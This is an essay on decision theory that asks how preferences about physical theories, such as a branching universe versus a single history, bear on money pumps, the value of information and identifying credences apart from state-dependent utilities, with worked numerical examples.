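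On either rule, her choice can change with her beliefs. With k = 5 and c = 0.2, the astronaut prefers the coin by 1.9 to 1.8. If a new argument lowers her credence in branching to 0.1, she prefers being an astronaut by 1.4 to 1.2. If she later finds a flaw in the argument, she will want the coin again. The utilities of her five worlds stay the same throughout.

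## Which preferences about physics are inconsistent, and how does it show?

New evidence about branching can change what the would-be astronaut chooses, but not what she values. Someone else might come to value different things after learning that the universe branches. Their choices can look alike, since each may want one career before the discovery and another after it. But a dealer who offers the right trades can take money from the person whose values change and give her nothing in return, which he cannot do to the astronaut.

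### Conditional and changing preferences

When an agent with a fixed utility function learns that theory T is true, she rules out every world in which T is false. Her credences in the remaining worlds rise in proportion, and the utilities of those worlds don't change. So her ranking after learning T matches the one she already had on the supposition that T is true.

We can test which kind of preference an agent has by asking her to rank her options on the supposition that the universe branches, and then to predict how she would rank them if she learned that it does. If the two rankings agree, her preference is conditional, whereas a difference means she expects her preferences to change.

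In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) discusses several people who expect such a change. One of them, Fernando, can sign an irrevocable agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He wants to sign it now, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He doesn't expect to learn anything about charities or children that would justify the new preference.

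A discovery in physics could have a similar effect. Suppose Nora expects proof that the universe branches to astonish her so much that she would want to become a philosopher and spend her life thinking about it. Today, though, she most wants to be an astronaut, whether or not the universe branches.

### A sure loss

Let Nora's credence in branching be 0.5. Under either theory, being an astronaut now has utility 1 for her and being a philosopher has utility 0. If she learns that the universe branches, the two numbers will change places. She holds a ticket that will make her a philosopher if the universe branches and an astronaut if it has one history. A dealer makes her two offers, with prices in the same units as her utilities:

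1. Before anyone knows the physics, Nora can pay 0.1 to exchange her ticket for one that makes her an astronaut either way. By her present utilities, the old ticket is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the new one is worth 1, so she accepts.
2. Physicists then settle the question. If the universe branches, the dealer offers to return the original ticket for another 0.1. Nora now wants to be a philosopher, so she accepts again.

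| | With the original ticket | After the trades |
|---|---|---|
| One history | astronaut | astronaut, 0.1 poorer |
| Branching | philosopher | philosopher, 0.2 poorer |

Whatever the physics, Nora ends up with the career that her first ticket would have given her for free.

The example follows one in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to expected utility. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Offering the first pair of options only if a coin lands heads halves the chances to 50% and 45%, which gives the second pair. Before the toss, someone with these preferences pays a penny to move a switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands heads, she faces the first pair and pays another penny to move the switch back.

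Unlike Nora, Clara has conditional preferences. She already wants to be a philosopher if the universe branches and an astronaut if it doesn't. Her utility is 1 for the career she wants under each theory and 0 for the other. The original ticket is worth 1 to her and "astronaut either way" only 0.5, so she refuses the dealer's first offer.

The same holds for any agent with a fixed utility function. The two tickets differ only if the universe branches. If she would pay to get the first ticket back on learning that the universe branches, she must already prefer it in that case. The first exchange would then leave her worse off if the universe branches, and would change only how much money she has if there is a single history.

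Nora could also protect herself by thinking ahead. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, finds this simple kind of exploitation unconvincing because an agent who knows all the offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one. Nora can foresee that she will buy the first ticket back if the universe branches. By her present utilities, accepting the first offer is therefore worth 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.35. Keeping the ticket is worth 0.5, so she should refuse.

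Foresight doesn't protect her from every dealer. Suppose she starts with "astronaut either way" and a free right to switch to philosophy if physicists confirm branching. She foresees that she would use this right, which reduces the value of her position from 1 to 0.5, so she pays the dealer 0.1 to cancel it. She has paid for "astronaut either way", which she could have kept for free by leaving the right unused. Gustafsson designs a similar trap for people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which the victim pays at the first step.

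### What is information about physics worth?

The two women also regard news about physics differently. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational agent never does worse, in expectation, by gathering free information before choosing. The philosopher Janina Hosiasson had already proved this in 1931.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. An agent who chooses now has to pick one act for all the possible answers to her question. An agent who first learns the answer can pick the best act for that answer. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can either impose one tax system on all the American states or give each state whichever system raises its residents' income most. The second policy can't produce a lower total, because no state does worse under its own best system than under the common one. In symbols, with Cr(E) as the agent's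 credence in answer E:

- Choosing now: the maximum, over acts A, of the sum over answers E of Cr(E) × EU(A given E)
- Choosing after learning: the sum over answers E of Cr(E) × the maximum, over acts A, of EU(A given E)

The second quantity is always at least as large as the first. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a version of the proof that uses the utility of an act in a state, so the proof still works when the same act has different utilities under different theories.

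For the would-be astronaut with c = 0.5 and k = 1, the calculation is short:

| Plan | One history | Branching | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronaut | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantum coin | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Learn the physics, then choose | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The information is worth 0.25 to her. In general it is worth the smaller of 0.5ck and 0.5(1 − c). With c = 0.2, the value is 0.1 if k = 1 and 0.4 if k = 5, because with a larger scale factor she loses more by missing the mixture in a branching universe. The constant b has no effect here either, so dreading life in a branching universe does not by itself give her a reason to avoid finding out.

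Fallible evidence is also worth having. Suppose a panel of experts gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever theory is true. If they report branching, her credence in branching rises to 0.8 and the coin's expected utility is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.3. If they report one history, she becomes an astronaut, with utility 1. The two reports are equally likely, so consulting the panel first has an expected utility of 1.15, compared with 1 for choosing now.

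Nora should want to avoid the same information. If she chooses a career before learning the physics, she becomes an astronaut, with utility 1. If she learns the physics first, there is a 0.5 chance that she will become a philosopher, which lowers the value of her future to 0.5 by her present utilities. She would therefore give up to 0.5 units of utility to remain ignorant. If Clara has to choose between the two careers without knowing the physics, either choice is worth 0.5 to her. Learning the physics first raises the value of her choice to 1, so she would give up to 0.5 units of utility to find out. Good's theorem doesn't apply to Nora because its proof assumes that the later choice serves the agent's present utilities. Schwarz makes this assumption explicit in his version of the theorem, where the agent's basic desires do not change.

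However, people can wish to avoid information even when their preferences don't change. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the villain is. This would spoil the novel, so she prefers to choose without knowing. Good's proof assumes that learning the answer doesn't affect how good each act is, and here it does. For the same reason, an astronaut who hopes there is more than one history could reasonably avoid finding out, if learning that there is only one would leave her brooding about it for the rest of her career.

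Ahmed and Salow describe another exception. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. Someone who looks at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54, and two of these three are even. So looking always gives her a credence of two thirds in the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. If a bet on odd or even costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins, she will buy the losing bet after looking and no bet otherwise. The example requires that she can't tell exactly what evidence she has received, since otherwise she could work out the hand's position. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the example is controversial. This problem would rarely arise in physics, because experiments usually produce a recorded result.

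An exception more relevant to physics is agents without exact credences, since many people would hesitate to give a single number for their credence in branching. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under the decision theories they consider plausible.

### Hedging between theories

A person who is unsure which of two physical theories is true may want something good to happen under either one. This is usually consistent with expected utility. If she has credence 0.5 in each theory, she should prefer an arrangement worth 0.7 under both to one worth 1 under one theory and 0 under the other. But her preference is inconsistent with expected utility if she places extra value on having good outcomes spread across the theories, beyond the value of what she gets under each.

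The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar problem for Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. In a common version of his example, two patients need the same kidney, and giving it to either would be equally good. Tossing a coin still seems better than simply giving the kidney to one of them, because the toss gives each patient a chance. But the independence axiom implies that if the two outcomes are equally good, the toss is no better than either.

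We can replace the patients with a person's two ambitions. Suppose she likes being an astronaut and being a philosopher equally under either theory, but wants each ambition to succeed under one of them.

| Act | One history | Branching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | astronaut | astronaut |
| 2 | astronaut | philosopher |
| 3 | philosopher | astronaut |
| 4 | philosopher | philosopher |

She prefers act 2 to act 1 and act 3 to act 4. Acts 1 and 2 give her the same career if the universe has a single history, so by the sure-thing principle only their results under branching should matter. She can therefore prefer act 2 only if being a philosopher is better than being an astronaut when the universe branches. Acts 3 and 4 also give her the same career in a single history, but she can prefer act 3 only if being an astronaut is better under branching. No utilities for the four combinations of career and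 theory can satisfy both requirements, whatever her credences.

The would-be astronaut's wish for a mixture of careers is different. In a branching universe that contains the mixture, both an astronaut and a philosopher exist. Under act 2, only one of the careers ever exists, and which one depends on the physics.

A wish to avoid relying on disputed physics can also be inconsistent. People disagree about how likely branching is, but anyone can have credence 0.5 that a distant digit of π is even. A cautious person might prefer a bet that pays $100 if the digit is even to one that pays $100 if the universe branches. She might also prefer a $100 bet that the digit is odd to a $100 bet that there is only one history. Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion. Scale factors can't explain it. If her credence in branching is c, and the prize is worth 1 in a single history and k in a branching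 universe, the first preference requires 1 − c to be greater than ck, and the second requires the reverse.

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) shows that such a person must expect her preferences to disappear or reverse. The digit and the physics "match" if the digit is even and the universe branches, or if the digit is odd and there is one history. Suppose she is about to learn whether they match.

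- If they match, the bets on "even" and on "branching" win in the same cases, so she is indifferent between them. The same goes for the bets on "odd" and on "one history".
- If they don't match, the bet on "even" wins exactly when the bet on "one history" does, and the bet on "odd" wins exactly when the bet on "branching" does.

Suppose she learns that "even" and "branching" don't match. If she would then like "branching" at least as much as "even", neither answer to whether they match leaves her preferring "even" to "branching", although she does now. If she would still prefer "even", she must also prefer "one history" to "odd", because "one history" now wins in the same cases as "even", and "odd" in the same cases as "branching". Then neither answer leaves her preferring "odd" to "one history", although she does now.

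This argument assumes that once a person has ruled something out, she no longer cares what her options would have given her in that case. This assumption concerns her preferences after learning. The argument doesn't use the sure-thing principle, which concerns preferences before learning and which ambiguity-averse people often reject. Elga and Gustafsson then argue that anyone who foresees such a reversal can be exploited.

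### Describing the outcomes more finely

The hedger can reply that the table leaves out something she cares about. If there is one history, she is an astronaut under both acts, but if the universe had branched, she would still have been an astronaut under act 1 and would have been a philosopher under act 2. If these are different outcomes, acts 1 and 2 no longer agree in a single history, and the sure-thing principle doesn't apply. Diamond's patients can say something similar, since receiving a kidney after a fair toss seems different from receiving it through favouritism.

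However, this reply can be used to excuse any choice. Gustafsson considers someone who avoids exploitation by distinguishing "A for a small fee" from "A for a small fee when I could have kept A for free". If agents may draw any distinction they like, the axioms no longer rule out any pattern of behaviour.

Philosophers have therefore proposed rules for which distinctions to allow. John Broome's rule treats two outcomes as different exactly when a rational person may prefer one to the other. Gustafsson proposes that they are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The rules give different results for outcomes so unlike each other that a rational person could neither rank them nor be indifferent. Broome's rule would count these as the same outcome, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

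Both rules allow the astronaut to distinguish a coin toss in a single history from a coin toss in a branching universe, because the two universes contain different lives. It is harder to say whether the rules help the hedger. Someone who receives no kidney may complain that nobody gave her a chance, but the hedger's abandoned ambition is not a person who could have such a complaint. If the hedger knew that there was one history and that she was an astronaut, she would have to care about what she would have done under laws of physics that don't hold. Perhaps a rational person may care about this, but whether that concern makes sense has to be argued separately, because the finer description alone doesn't settle it.

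Nora could also redescribe her outcomes by saying that she wants to be a philosopher only in a branching universe that she knows to be branching. If this describes what she wants now, she no longer expects her preferences to change. She should refuse the dealer's first offer, because she already wants the career she would have after learning the truth. But Nora, as first described, regards that future career as a loss.

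### Two formulations of one theory

Gustafsson's rule also helps with preferences that depend on how physicists write down a theory. Quantum mechanics has two standard formulations. In the Schrödinger picture, a system's state changes over time while the mathematical objects that represent measurable quantities stay fixed. In the Heisenberg picture, those objects change while the state stays fixed.

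The two pictures give the same predictions. Let ψ be the initial state, A the object that represents the measured quantity, and R the operation that carries the state forward to the time of measurement. The average result in the Schrödinger picture is the left-hand side of this equation, and the average in the Heisenberg picture is the right-hand side:

⟨Rψ, A(Rψ)⟩ = ⟨ψ, (R†AR)ψ⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, a way of multiplying two states to get a number, and R† is the operation that makes the equation true for all states. For example, suppose an electron's spin points up and a magnetic field turns it by 90 degrees. The probability of then measuring "up" is the squared cosine of half that angle, which is 0.5. In the Heisenberg picture, the spin stays still and the direction of measurement turns by 90 degrees the other way. The angle between the spin and the direction of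 measurement is still 90 degrees, so the probability is still 0.5.

Suppose someone wants to be an astronaut if the Schrödinger picture is true and a philosopher if the Heisenberg picture is true. A dealer who describes her universe in Heisenberg's notation can sell her a career in philosophy for 0.1. He can then rewrite the equations in Schrödinger's notation and charge her another 0.1 to become an astronaut again, even though she has learned nothing about the universe in between.

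Her preferences can't be joined into one utility function, because the Heisenberg picture correctly describes every world that the Schrödinger picture does. She would have to give the same world two different utilities.

Agreement about experiments isn't enough to make two theories equivalent in this way, since Bohmian mechanics and the Everett reading agree about ordinary ones and still describe different universes. A better test is whether we can translate every claim that one theory makes about what exists into a claim of the other, without losing anything. We can do this for the Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures. We can't do it for Bohmian mechanics and the Everett reading, since Bohm's particles have no counterpart in Everett's theory. (A preference about those particles would then have no object, which is a separate difficulty.)

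Things happen in both the Schrödinger picture, where the state changes, and the Heisenberg picture, where the state stays still but the measurable quantities change. A preference for a universe in which things happen therefore doesn't favor either picture. Someone who thinks the pictures describe different worlds, and prefers the one where the state changes, would have to believe that the state is a real thing and that its change is a further fact, beyond everything the two pictures agree on.

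Absolute rest, which Newton believed in, is a less clear case. His laws work equally well if the whole universe is drifting at a constant velocity, so two people who agree about all relative motions could disagree about whether "at rest" and "drifting" describe two universes or one. An agent who is unsure can treat them as two, but she needs a credence in each and a reason to care about the difference. If she is indifferent between them, she can leave the question open, because her utility function will be the same either way.

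### What do the losses prove?

Philosophers call these arguments money pumps, and they disagree about whether a possible loss shows that someone is irrational. Gustafsson believes that money pumps can justify most of the axioms of expected utility theory, but only if the agent's preferences stay the same throughout and she knows the whole series of offers in advance. She must know the offers because anyone can lose money to a person who knows more.

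Nora doesn't meet the last condition. Before and after the discovery, she is more like two people with different tastes. A dealer could also exploit a married couple with a joint bank account by selling something to the husband and buying it back cheaply from the wife, although neither has inconsistent preferences. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in revising one's preferences. Nora's losses show that her earlier and later wants conflict, but not that either is mistaken.

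Pettigrew also denies that exploitability implies irrationality. He proposes that people whose values change should decide by a weighted average of the utilities they have at different times. If Nora gave equal weight to her present utilities and the ones she would have after learning the truth, both careers would have utility 0.5 in a branching universe. The dealer's two tickets would then be equally good, and she wouldn't pay for either exchange. The threat of exploitation doesn't determine how much weight her later self deserves.

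Nora could also avoid being exploited by making a plan and keeping to it. A resolute Nora would pay 0.1 for "astronaut either way" and refuse the dealer's second offer, even if she had come to want philosophy, so she would get what she originally wanted. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that resolute people cannot be exploited, but denies that rationality requires them to be resolute. On this view, rationality applies to each action separately, so a person can act rationally at every moment without being consistent over time. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice as a defence of the preferences he criticises.

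*Money Pump with Foresight* also casts doubt on money pumps against people whose preferences don't change. It compares them with bets against someone whose present credences differ from those she expects to have later. A person who expects a drug to make her overconfident tomorrow has good reason to distrust tomorrow's credences, even though a bookmaker can exploit the mismatch. So the possibility of a loss may be a reason to look for a mistake without proving there is one.

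Even if these critics are right, some preferences about physics remain inconsistent. The person who chooses her career based on the notation ranks being an astronaut both above and below being a philosopher in the same world. The hedger's preferences lead to the same contradiction unless she can defend her finer distinctions between outcomes. We can find both problems by comparing each person's rankings, without offering either of them a trade.

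## Can choices show how far an agent believes a theory and how far it cares?

Iris and Vera both have the would-be astronaut's preferences under each theory, and both are indifferent between the coin and being an astronaut. Iris's credence in branching is 0.5, and her scale factor is 1. Vera's credence is 0.2, but her scale factor is 4, so for her much more is at stake if the universe branches.

| Option | Iris (c = 0.5, k = 1) | Vera (c = 0.2, k = 4) |
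|---|---|---|
| Astronaut | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 |
| Philosopher | 0 | 0 |
| Quantum coin | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.6 |

Every number in Vera's column is 1.6 times the corresponding number in Iris's, so they will always make the same choices. Even an observer who knew their preferences under each theory could not tell from any number of choices which of them doubts branching. Economists call this the identification problem.

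### Why choices reveal only a product

Suppose, as Anscombe and Aumann did, that an act can give a lottery under each theory, and that the agent's preferences among acts satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Then some function V gives each act a value, and the value of an even chance of two acts is the average of their values.

Let f be the act "astronaut if there is one history, coin if the universe branches", and let h be "philosopher whatever the physics". We can combine them into two more acts:

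- f₁: astronaut if there is one history, philosopher if the universe branches
- f₂: philosopher if there is one history, coin if the universe branches

Now compare an even chance of f or h with an even chance of f₁ or f₂, where a distant digit of π decides. If there is one history, both arrangements give an even chance of being an astronaut or a philosopher. If the universe branches, both give an even chance of the coin or philosophy everywhere. The arrangements are therefore the same act and have the same value:

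½V(f) + ½V(h) = ½V(f₁) + ½V(f₂)

If we set V(h) to 0, then V(f) = V(f₁) + V(f₂). The value of f₁ depends only on what f leads to in a single history, and the value of f₂ only on what f leads to in a branching universe. The same reasoning works for any act and any finite number of theories, so an act's value is a sum with one term for each theory.

Each term must rank lotteries the way u_T does, so it equals w_T × u_T plus a constant, for some positive weight w_T. The agent's choices determine these weights up to a common factor. In the expected utility formula, the weight is c_T × a_T, the credence times the scale factor. Any positive credences that add up to 1 will therefore fit the choices, if each scale factor a_T equals w_T / c_T. Iris's weights (0.5 and 0.5) are in the same ratio as Vera's (0.8 and 0.8).

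The economist Elias Tsakas gives the two-state version of this rescaling in *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), and points out that the problem would remain even if we knew all the agent's preferences among acts. We also can't find her credences by asking what she would give up for information. Learning the physics before choosing a career is worth 0.25 to Iris and 0.4 to Vera, but 0.4 is again 1.6 times 0.25, so they would give up the same things to learn it.

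### Assuming that a prize has a fixed value

The usual solution is to assume, as Savage did, that some prize is worth the same in every state, so that bets for this prize reveal beliefs.

A medical example in *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2023) shows how much depends on this assumption. A paralysed man may recover within a year. For $10,000, his wife can buy insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence in his recovery must be 0.9, because 0.9 × 10,000 = 0.1 × 90,000. But she may value money much more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, her credence in his recovery is only 0.1, because 0.1 × 10,000 × 81 = 0.9 × 90,000.

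The wife can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. She prefers more money to less in both states, and her utility is linear in money in both. But the probabilities Savage's theorem assigns to her need not be her credences. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* makes the same criticism, that the agent's choices are not what makes Savage's probabilities unique.

The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the probabilities we infer from someone's choices can depend on which prize we assume has a fixed value. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 200 yen in another, and someone is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first state and receiving a dollar in the second. Her choices are compatible with two descriptions. If dollars have a fixed value, she thinks the states equally likely. If yen have a fixed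 value, the dollar is worth twice as much in the second state, so she must think the first state twice as likely.

The credence we infer from the astronaut's preferences similarly depends on how we scale utilities across the two theories. If we set k = 1, as Gaifman and Liu's method does, anyone who chooses like Iris and Vera has credence 0.5 in branching. We could instead assume that the distance in utility from the worst arrangement to the best is the same under both theories. Before scaling, that distance is 1 in a single history and 1.5 in the branching column, so k would be 2/3 and the credence would be 0.6.

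### Asking about imaginary cases

Other proposals collect more information about the agent. Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind suggested in 1983 asking what she would prefer if the states had probabilities we specify. For example, we can ask Iris and Vera how probable branching would have to be for the coin to be as good as being an astronaut. The two are equally good when pk = 1 − p, where p is the stated probability and k is the agent's scale factor. Iris answers 0.5 and Vera 0.2. Since p doesn't depend on what they believe, we can use their answers to work out their scale factors, 1 and 4, and then infer their credences from their ordinary choices.

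This method works for any pair of theories, including theories that no experiment could distinguish. Its weakness is that the answers aren't choices, as Baccelli's objection to Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries shows. An observer has to trust that Vera reasons with the stated probability and that she imagines the same stakes she acts on.

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also begin with hypothetical preferences, but they don't specify any probabilities. Their agent ranks lotteries supposing that one state obtains, or that one of several does. They require these rankings to meet the same condition they had used for groups of experts, which economists call extended Pareto. If the agent prefers x to y supposing that a collapse theory is true, and also supposing that a branching theory is true, she must prefer x to y supposing that one or the other is true.

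With a few more axioms, this condition implies that she ranks lotteries by expected utility, with probabilities that follow the usual rule for conditional probability. One of the axioms requires three states under which her preferences differ enough. The astronaut doesn't satisfy that axiom, because she ranks careers the same way under every one-history theory and so has only two different columns.

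Even if an agent satisfies all the axioms, her probabilities aren't unique, because we can change them and rescale the utilities as before. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi get a unique result by adding an assumption about two lotteries. The agent must prefer the same one in every state, and she must find each lottery just as good in one state as in any other. For preferences about physics, the two lotteries might be a year with migraines and a year without. This is close to assuming a prize with a fixed value, but the assumption is now about how the agent herself compares outcomes between theories. If she says that a migraine would be worse in a branching universe, the method doesn't apply to her.

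### Watching what changes

Drèze's method infers how much an agent minds a state from how hard he tries to avoid it, as with the archer and his target. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues that the problem can be solved even for agents who can't influence which state occurs, and that some models of belief are less exposed to it than others. Baccelli describes a common view that the problem can be solved only for agents who have such influence, which would make it unsolvable for preferences about physics.

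Physicists produce new information all the time, but a single report doesn't distinguish Iris from Vera. If the panel of experts who are right 80% of the time reports branching, Iris's credence in branching rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and Vera's from 0.2 to 0.5. Iris's weights are then 0.2 for a single history and 0.8 for branching, and Vera's are 0.5 and 0.5 × 4 = 2. Both women give branching four times the weight of a single history, so they still choose alike.

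The economist Jay Lu therefore looks at how often an agent makes each choice. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) proves that these frequencies reveal both the agent's beliefs and its state-dependent utilities if we observe the agent with two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other. If we already know how the information relates to the states, one source is enough.

The method relies on the fact that an agent who updates correctly expects her later credence to equal her present one on average. Vera gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 to the panel reporting branching. Her credence in branching would be 0.5 after that report and about 0.06 after the opposite one, which average to her present credence of 0.2 when weighted by the probability of each report. Suppose an observer wrongly assumes that her scale factor is 1. He takes her credence to be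 0.5 before the report, 0.8 after a report of branching and 0.2 after the opposite report. If the reports come as often as Vera expects, his later figures average 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.39. A correct updater who started at 0.5 would expect an average of 0.5, so the observer has misread Vera's credences.

Lu suggests applications to job hiring, loan approvals and medical advice. An employer assesses many applicants, some suitable and some not, so it makes sense to ask how often he gets each kind of report, but there is only one universe to assess. If we consulted a hundred independent panels, about 80 would report branching if the universe branches, and about 20 if it doesn't. Vera's figure of 32% reflects her uncertainty about which case holds, and a sequence of reports is unlikely to show that frequency.

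Offering her bets on what the panel will say would not reveal her 32% probability that it will report branching, because she values the prize four times as much if the universe branches. A bet on "branching" is worth 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.8 to her, and a bet on "one history" is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. She is therefore indifferent between the bets, as if she thought the two reports equally likely.

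### Bets on a proxy

*Belief identification by proxy* avoids this problem in the medical example by having the wife bet instead on which treatment her husband received. He joins a trial in which he has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received. So we can ask her to bet on the drug separately for the case where he recovers and the case where he doesn't, and in each case money will be worth the same to her whether he received the drug or the placebo.

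Suppose the bets show that her credence in his having received the drug is 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. Her overall credence that he received it must be 0.5, the chance she was told. If r is her credence that he recovers, then 0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.25. This includes the drug's possible benefit. Her credence that he received the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and her credence that he received the placebo is 0.5, so her credence in his recovering without the drug is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

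Tsakas compares this with instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption with a more plausible one about a carefully chosen variable. Choices still can't confirm that the wife is indifferent between drug and placebo once she knows the outcome, or that she believes the stated chance of 50%. But these assumptions are easier to accept than assuming that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

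For physics, we would need something that is more likely under one theory than the other and whose overall probability we know in advance. Experimental results don't meet the second condition. Each theory gives the probability of a result if that theory is true, but the agent's overall credence in the result also depends on how likely she thinks each theory is, which is the number we want to find. The drug trial works because researchers can decide at random who gets the drug. They have no comparable way to make branching more likely.

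Tsakas also suggests using a favourable prognosis from either an expert or a charlatan. We can adapt this to physics with a note that reads "the universe branches". Suppose the writer is equally likely to be an infallible expert or a charlatan who always writes those words. Vera doubts branching, so the note makes her suspect that a charlatan wrote it. Her credence that the writer is the expert falls from 1/2 to 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, while Iris's falls only to 1/3. An observer who assumed that Vera's credence in the expert was still 1/2 would calculate the wrong credence in branching, and he can't correct the 1/2 without already knowing how likely she thinks branching is. The same objection seems to apply to the medical version.

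Tsakas (2021) only tries to find out whether someone's reported credence is too high or too low. For instance, after a Democrat reports how likely her candidate is to win, the experimenter offers her two lotteries. One gives her an even chance of both a prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, or neither. The other gives her either the prize or the donation, with equal chances. If she prefers the first lottery, her reported probability of victory was too high. This method also requires an action that makes the state more likely, so we can't use it to check whether Vera's answer about branching is exaggerated.

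### Theories that no experiment separates

Experiments can change an agent's credences in classical and quantum physics, or in collapse theories and branching, and a bookmaker can settle a bet on the answer. But physicists usually hold that no experiment separates Bohmian mechanics from the Everett reading. (Antony Valentini has argued that Bohm's particles may once have had a different distribution, which could have left detectable traces.)

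By Bayes' theorem, an observation multiplies the ratio of the credences in two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they give to that observation. If Bohmian mechanics and the Everett reading always give the same probability, the ratio of probabilities is 1 and the ratio of credences doesn't change. No experiment could then provide the informative reports that Lu's method requires. A ticket that makes someone a philosopher if Everett is right and an astronaut if Bohm is right would also be worthless, because nobody would know which career to give her.

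She can still toss the quantum coin, which leads to one career if Bohm is right and to both if Everett is right, whether or not anyone ever finds out which is right. How much she values the toss therefore still shows something about her weights. Let m be the weight of branching divided by the weight of one history, and let being a philosopher have value 0. The toss is then worth (0.5 + 1.5m)/(1 + m) times as much as being an astronaut. Iris and Vera find the toss and being an astronaut equally good, so m = 1 for both of them.

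But this calculation uses the 1.5 from the branching column, which we know only because the women told us how they rank branching universes. If we had only their choices among the two careers, the coin and lotteries over these, we couldn't distinguish them from someone who values the mixture at 1.25 and gives branching twice the weight of a single history, since (0.5 + 2 × 1.25)/3 = 1. So for theories that no experiment can tell apart, choices alone can't determine even the products of credence and scale factor.

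### What Jeffrey's ranking determines

Jeffrey's framework starts from a ranking of propositions, which we can read as a ranking of possible news. The ranking includes comparisons between propositions that no act could let an agent choose between. If the constant b is zero, Vera would rather learn that she is an astronaut in a branching universe (utility 4) than in a single history (utility 1). Iris would be indifferent. Their rankings of news therefore differ even though their choices agree.

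The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that a sufficiently rich ranking of this kind has a representation by credences and utilities, but the representation is less unique than Savage's. Set the utility of a proposition that is certain to be true to 0, and choose a number t small enough that 1 + tU(X) is positive for every proposition X that the agent considers possible. We can then replace her credences and utilities as follows:

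- new credence in X = Cr(X) × (1 + tU(X))
- new utility of X = U(X) / (1 + tU(X))

The ranking stays the same, because the new utility rises whenever the old one does. Jeffrey's averaging rule still holds, because the product of credence and utility is the same as before for every proposition.

Suppose a woman has credence 0.5 in branching, with utility 0.4, and credence 0.5 in one history, with utility −0.4. With t = 0.5, her credence in branching becomes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and its utility becomes 0.4/1.2 ≈ 0.33. Her credence in one history becomes 0.4 and its utility becomes −0.5. Her ranking of news is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether her credence in branching is 0.5 and its utility 0.4, or her credence is 0.6 and its utility about 0.33.

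The credences are unique if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any nonzero t would then make 1 + tU(X) negative for some X. Another way to make them unique is to include the agent's judgments about which of two propositions is more likely, as James Joyce did in 1999. These judgments are direct evidence of belief, so this approach no longer derives belief from preference alone.

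### Is credence just a measure of care?

Some decision theorists see no need for a solution. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes an early view that treating a prize's value as fixed is only a convenient normalisation. The resulting probabilities may differ from the agent's real beliefs, but they correctly predict her choices among acts. Savage, however, told Aumann that the problem was serious, but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

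A bolder view is that agents have no separate beliefs that the probabilities could misrepresent. In a 2009 post on LessWrong, Wei Dai suggested that all possible worlds might be real and that a world's probability might represent how much a person cares about it. (Hilary Greaves has made a related proposal about the branches of a single universe.) On this view, Iris and Vera have the same attitude to branching, and "credence 0.5, scale factor 1" and "credence 0.2, scale factor 4" are two ways of writing it down.

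This view can account for learning, even though it may seem that evidence should affect only what we believe, not what we care about. An agent can multiply her weight for each theory by the probability that the theory gave to the evidence. After the panel's report, this rule gives branching four times the weight of a single history, as it did for Iris and Vera.

Predictions are harder to explain on this view. Before the panel reports, Iris expects it to say "branching" with probability 0.5 and Vera with probability 0.32. They bet alike, but Vera will be more surprised if that is the report. We can also compare a person's credences with the facts over many unrelated questions. If Vera has credence 0.2 in each of a hundred hypotheses and cares four times as much about what happens if they are true, she will bet as if each had a probability of one half. If about 20 turn out to be true, her credences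 were accurate and those of someone who expected 50 were not, although the weights alone don't distinguish the two people.

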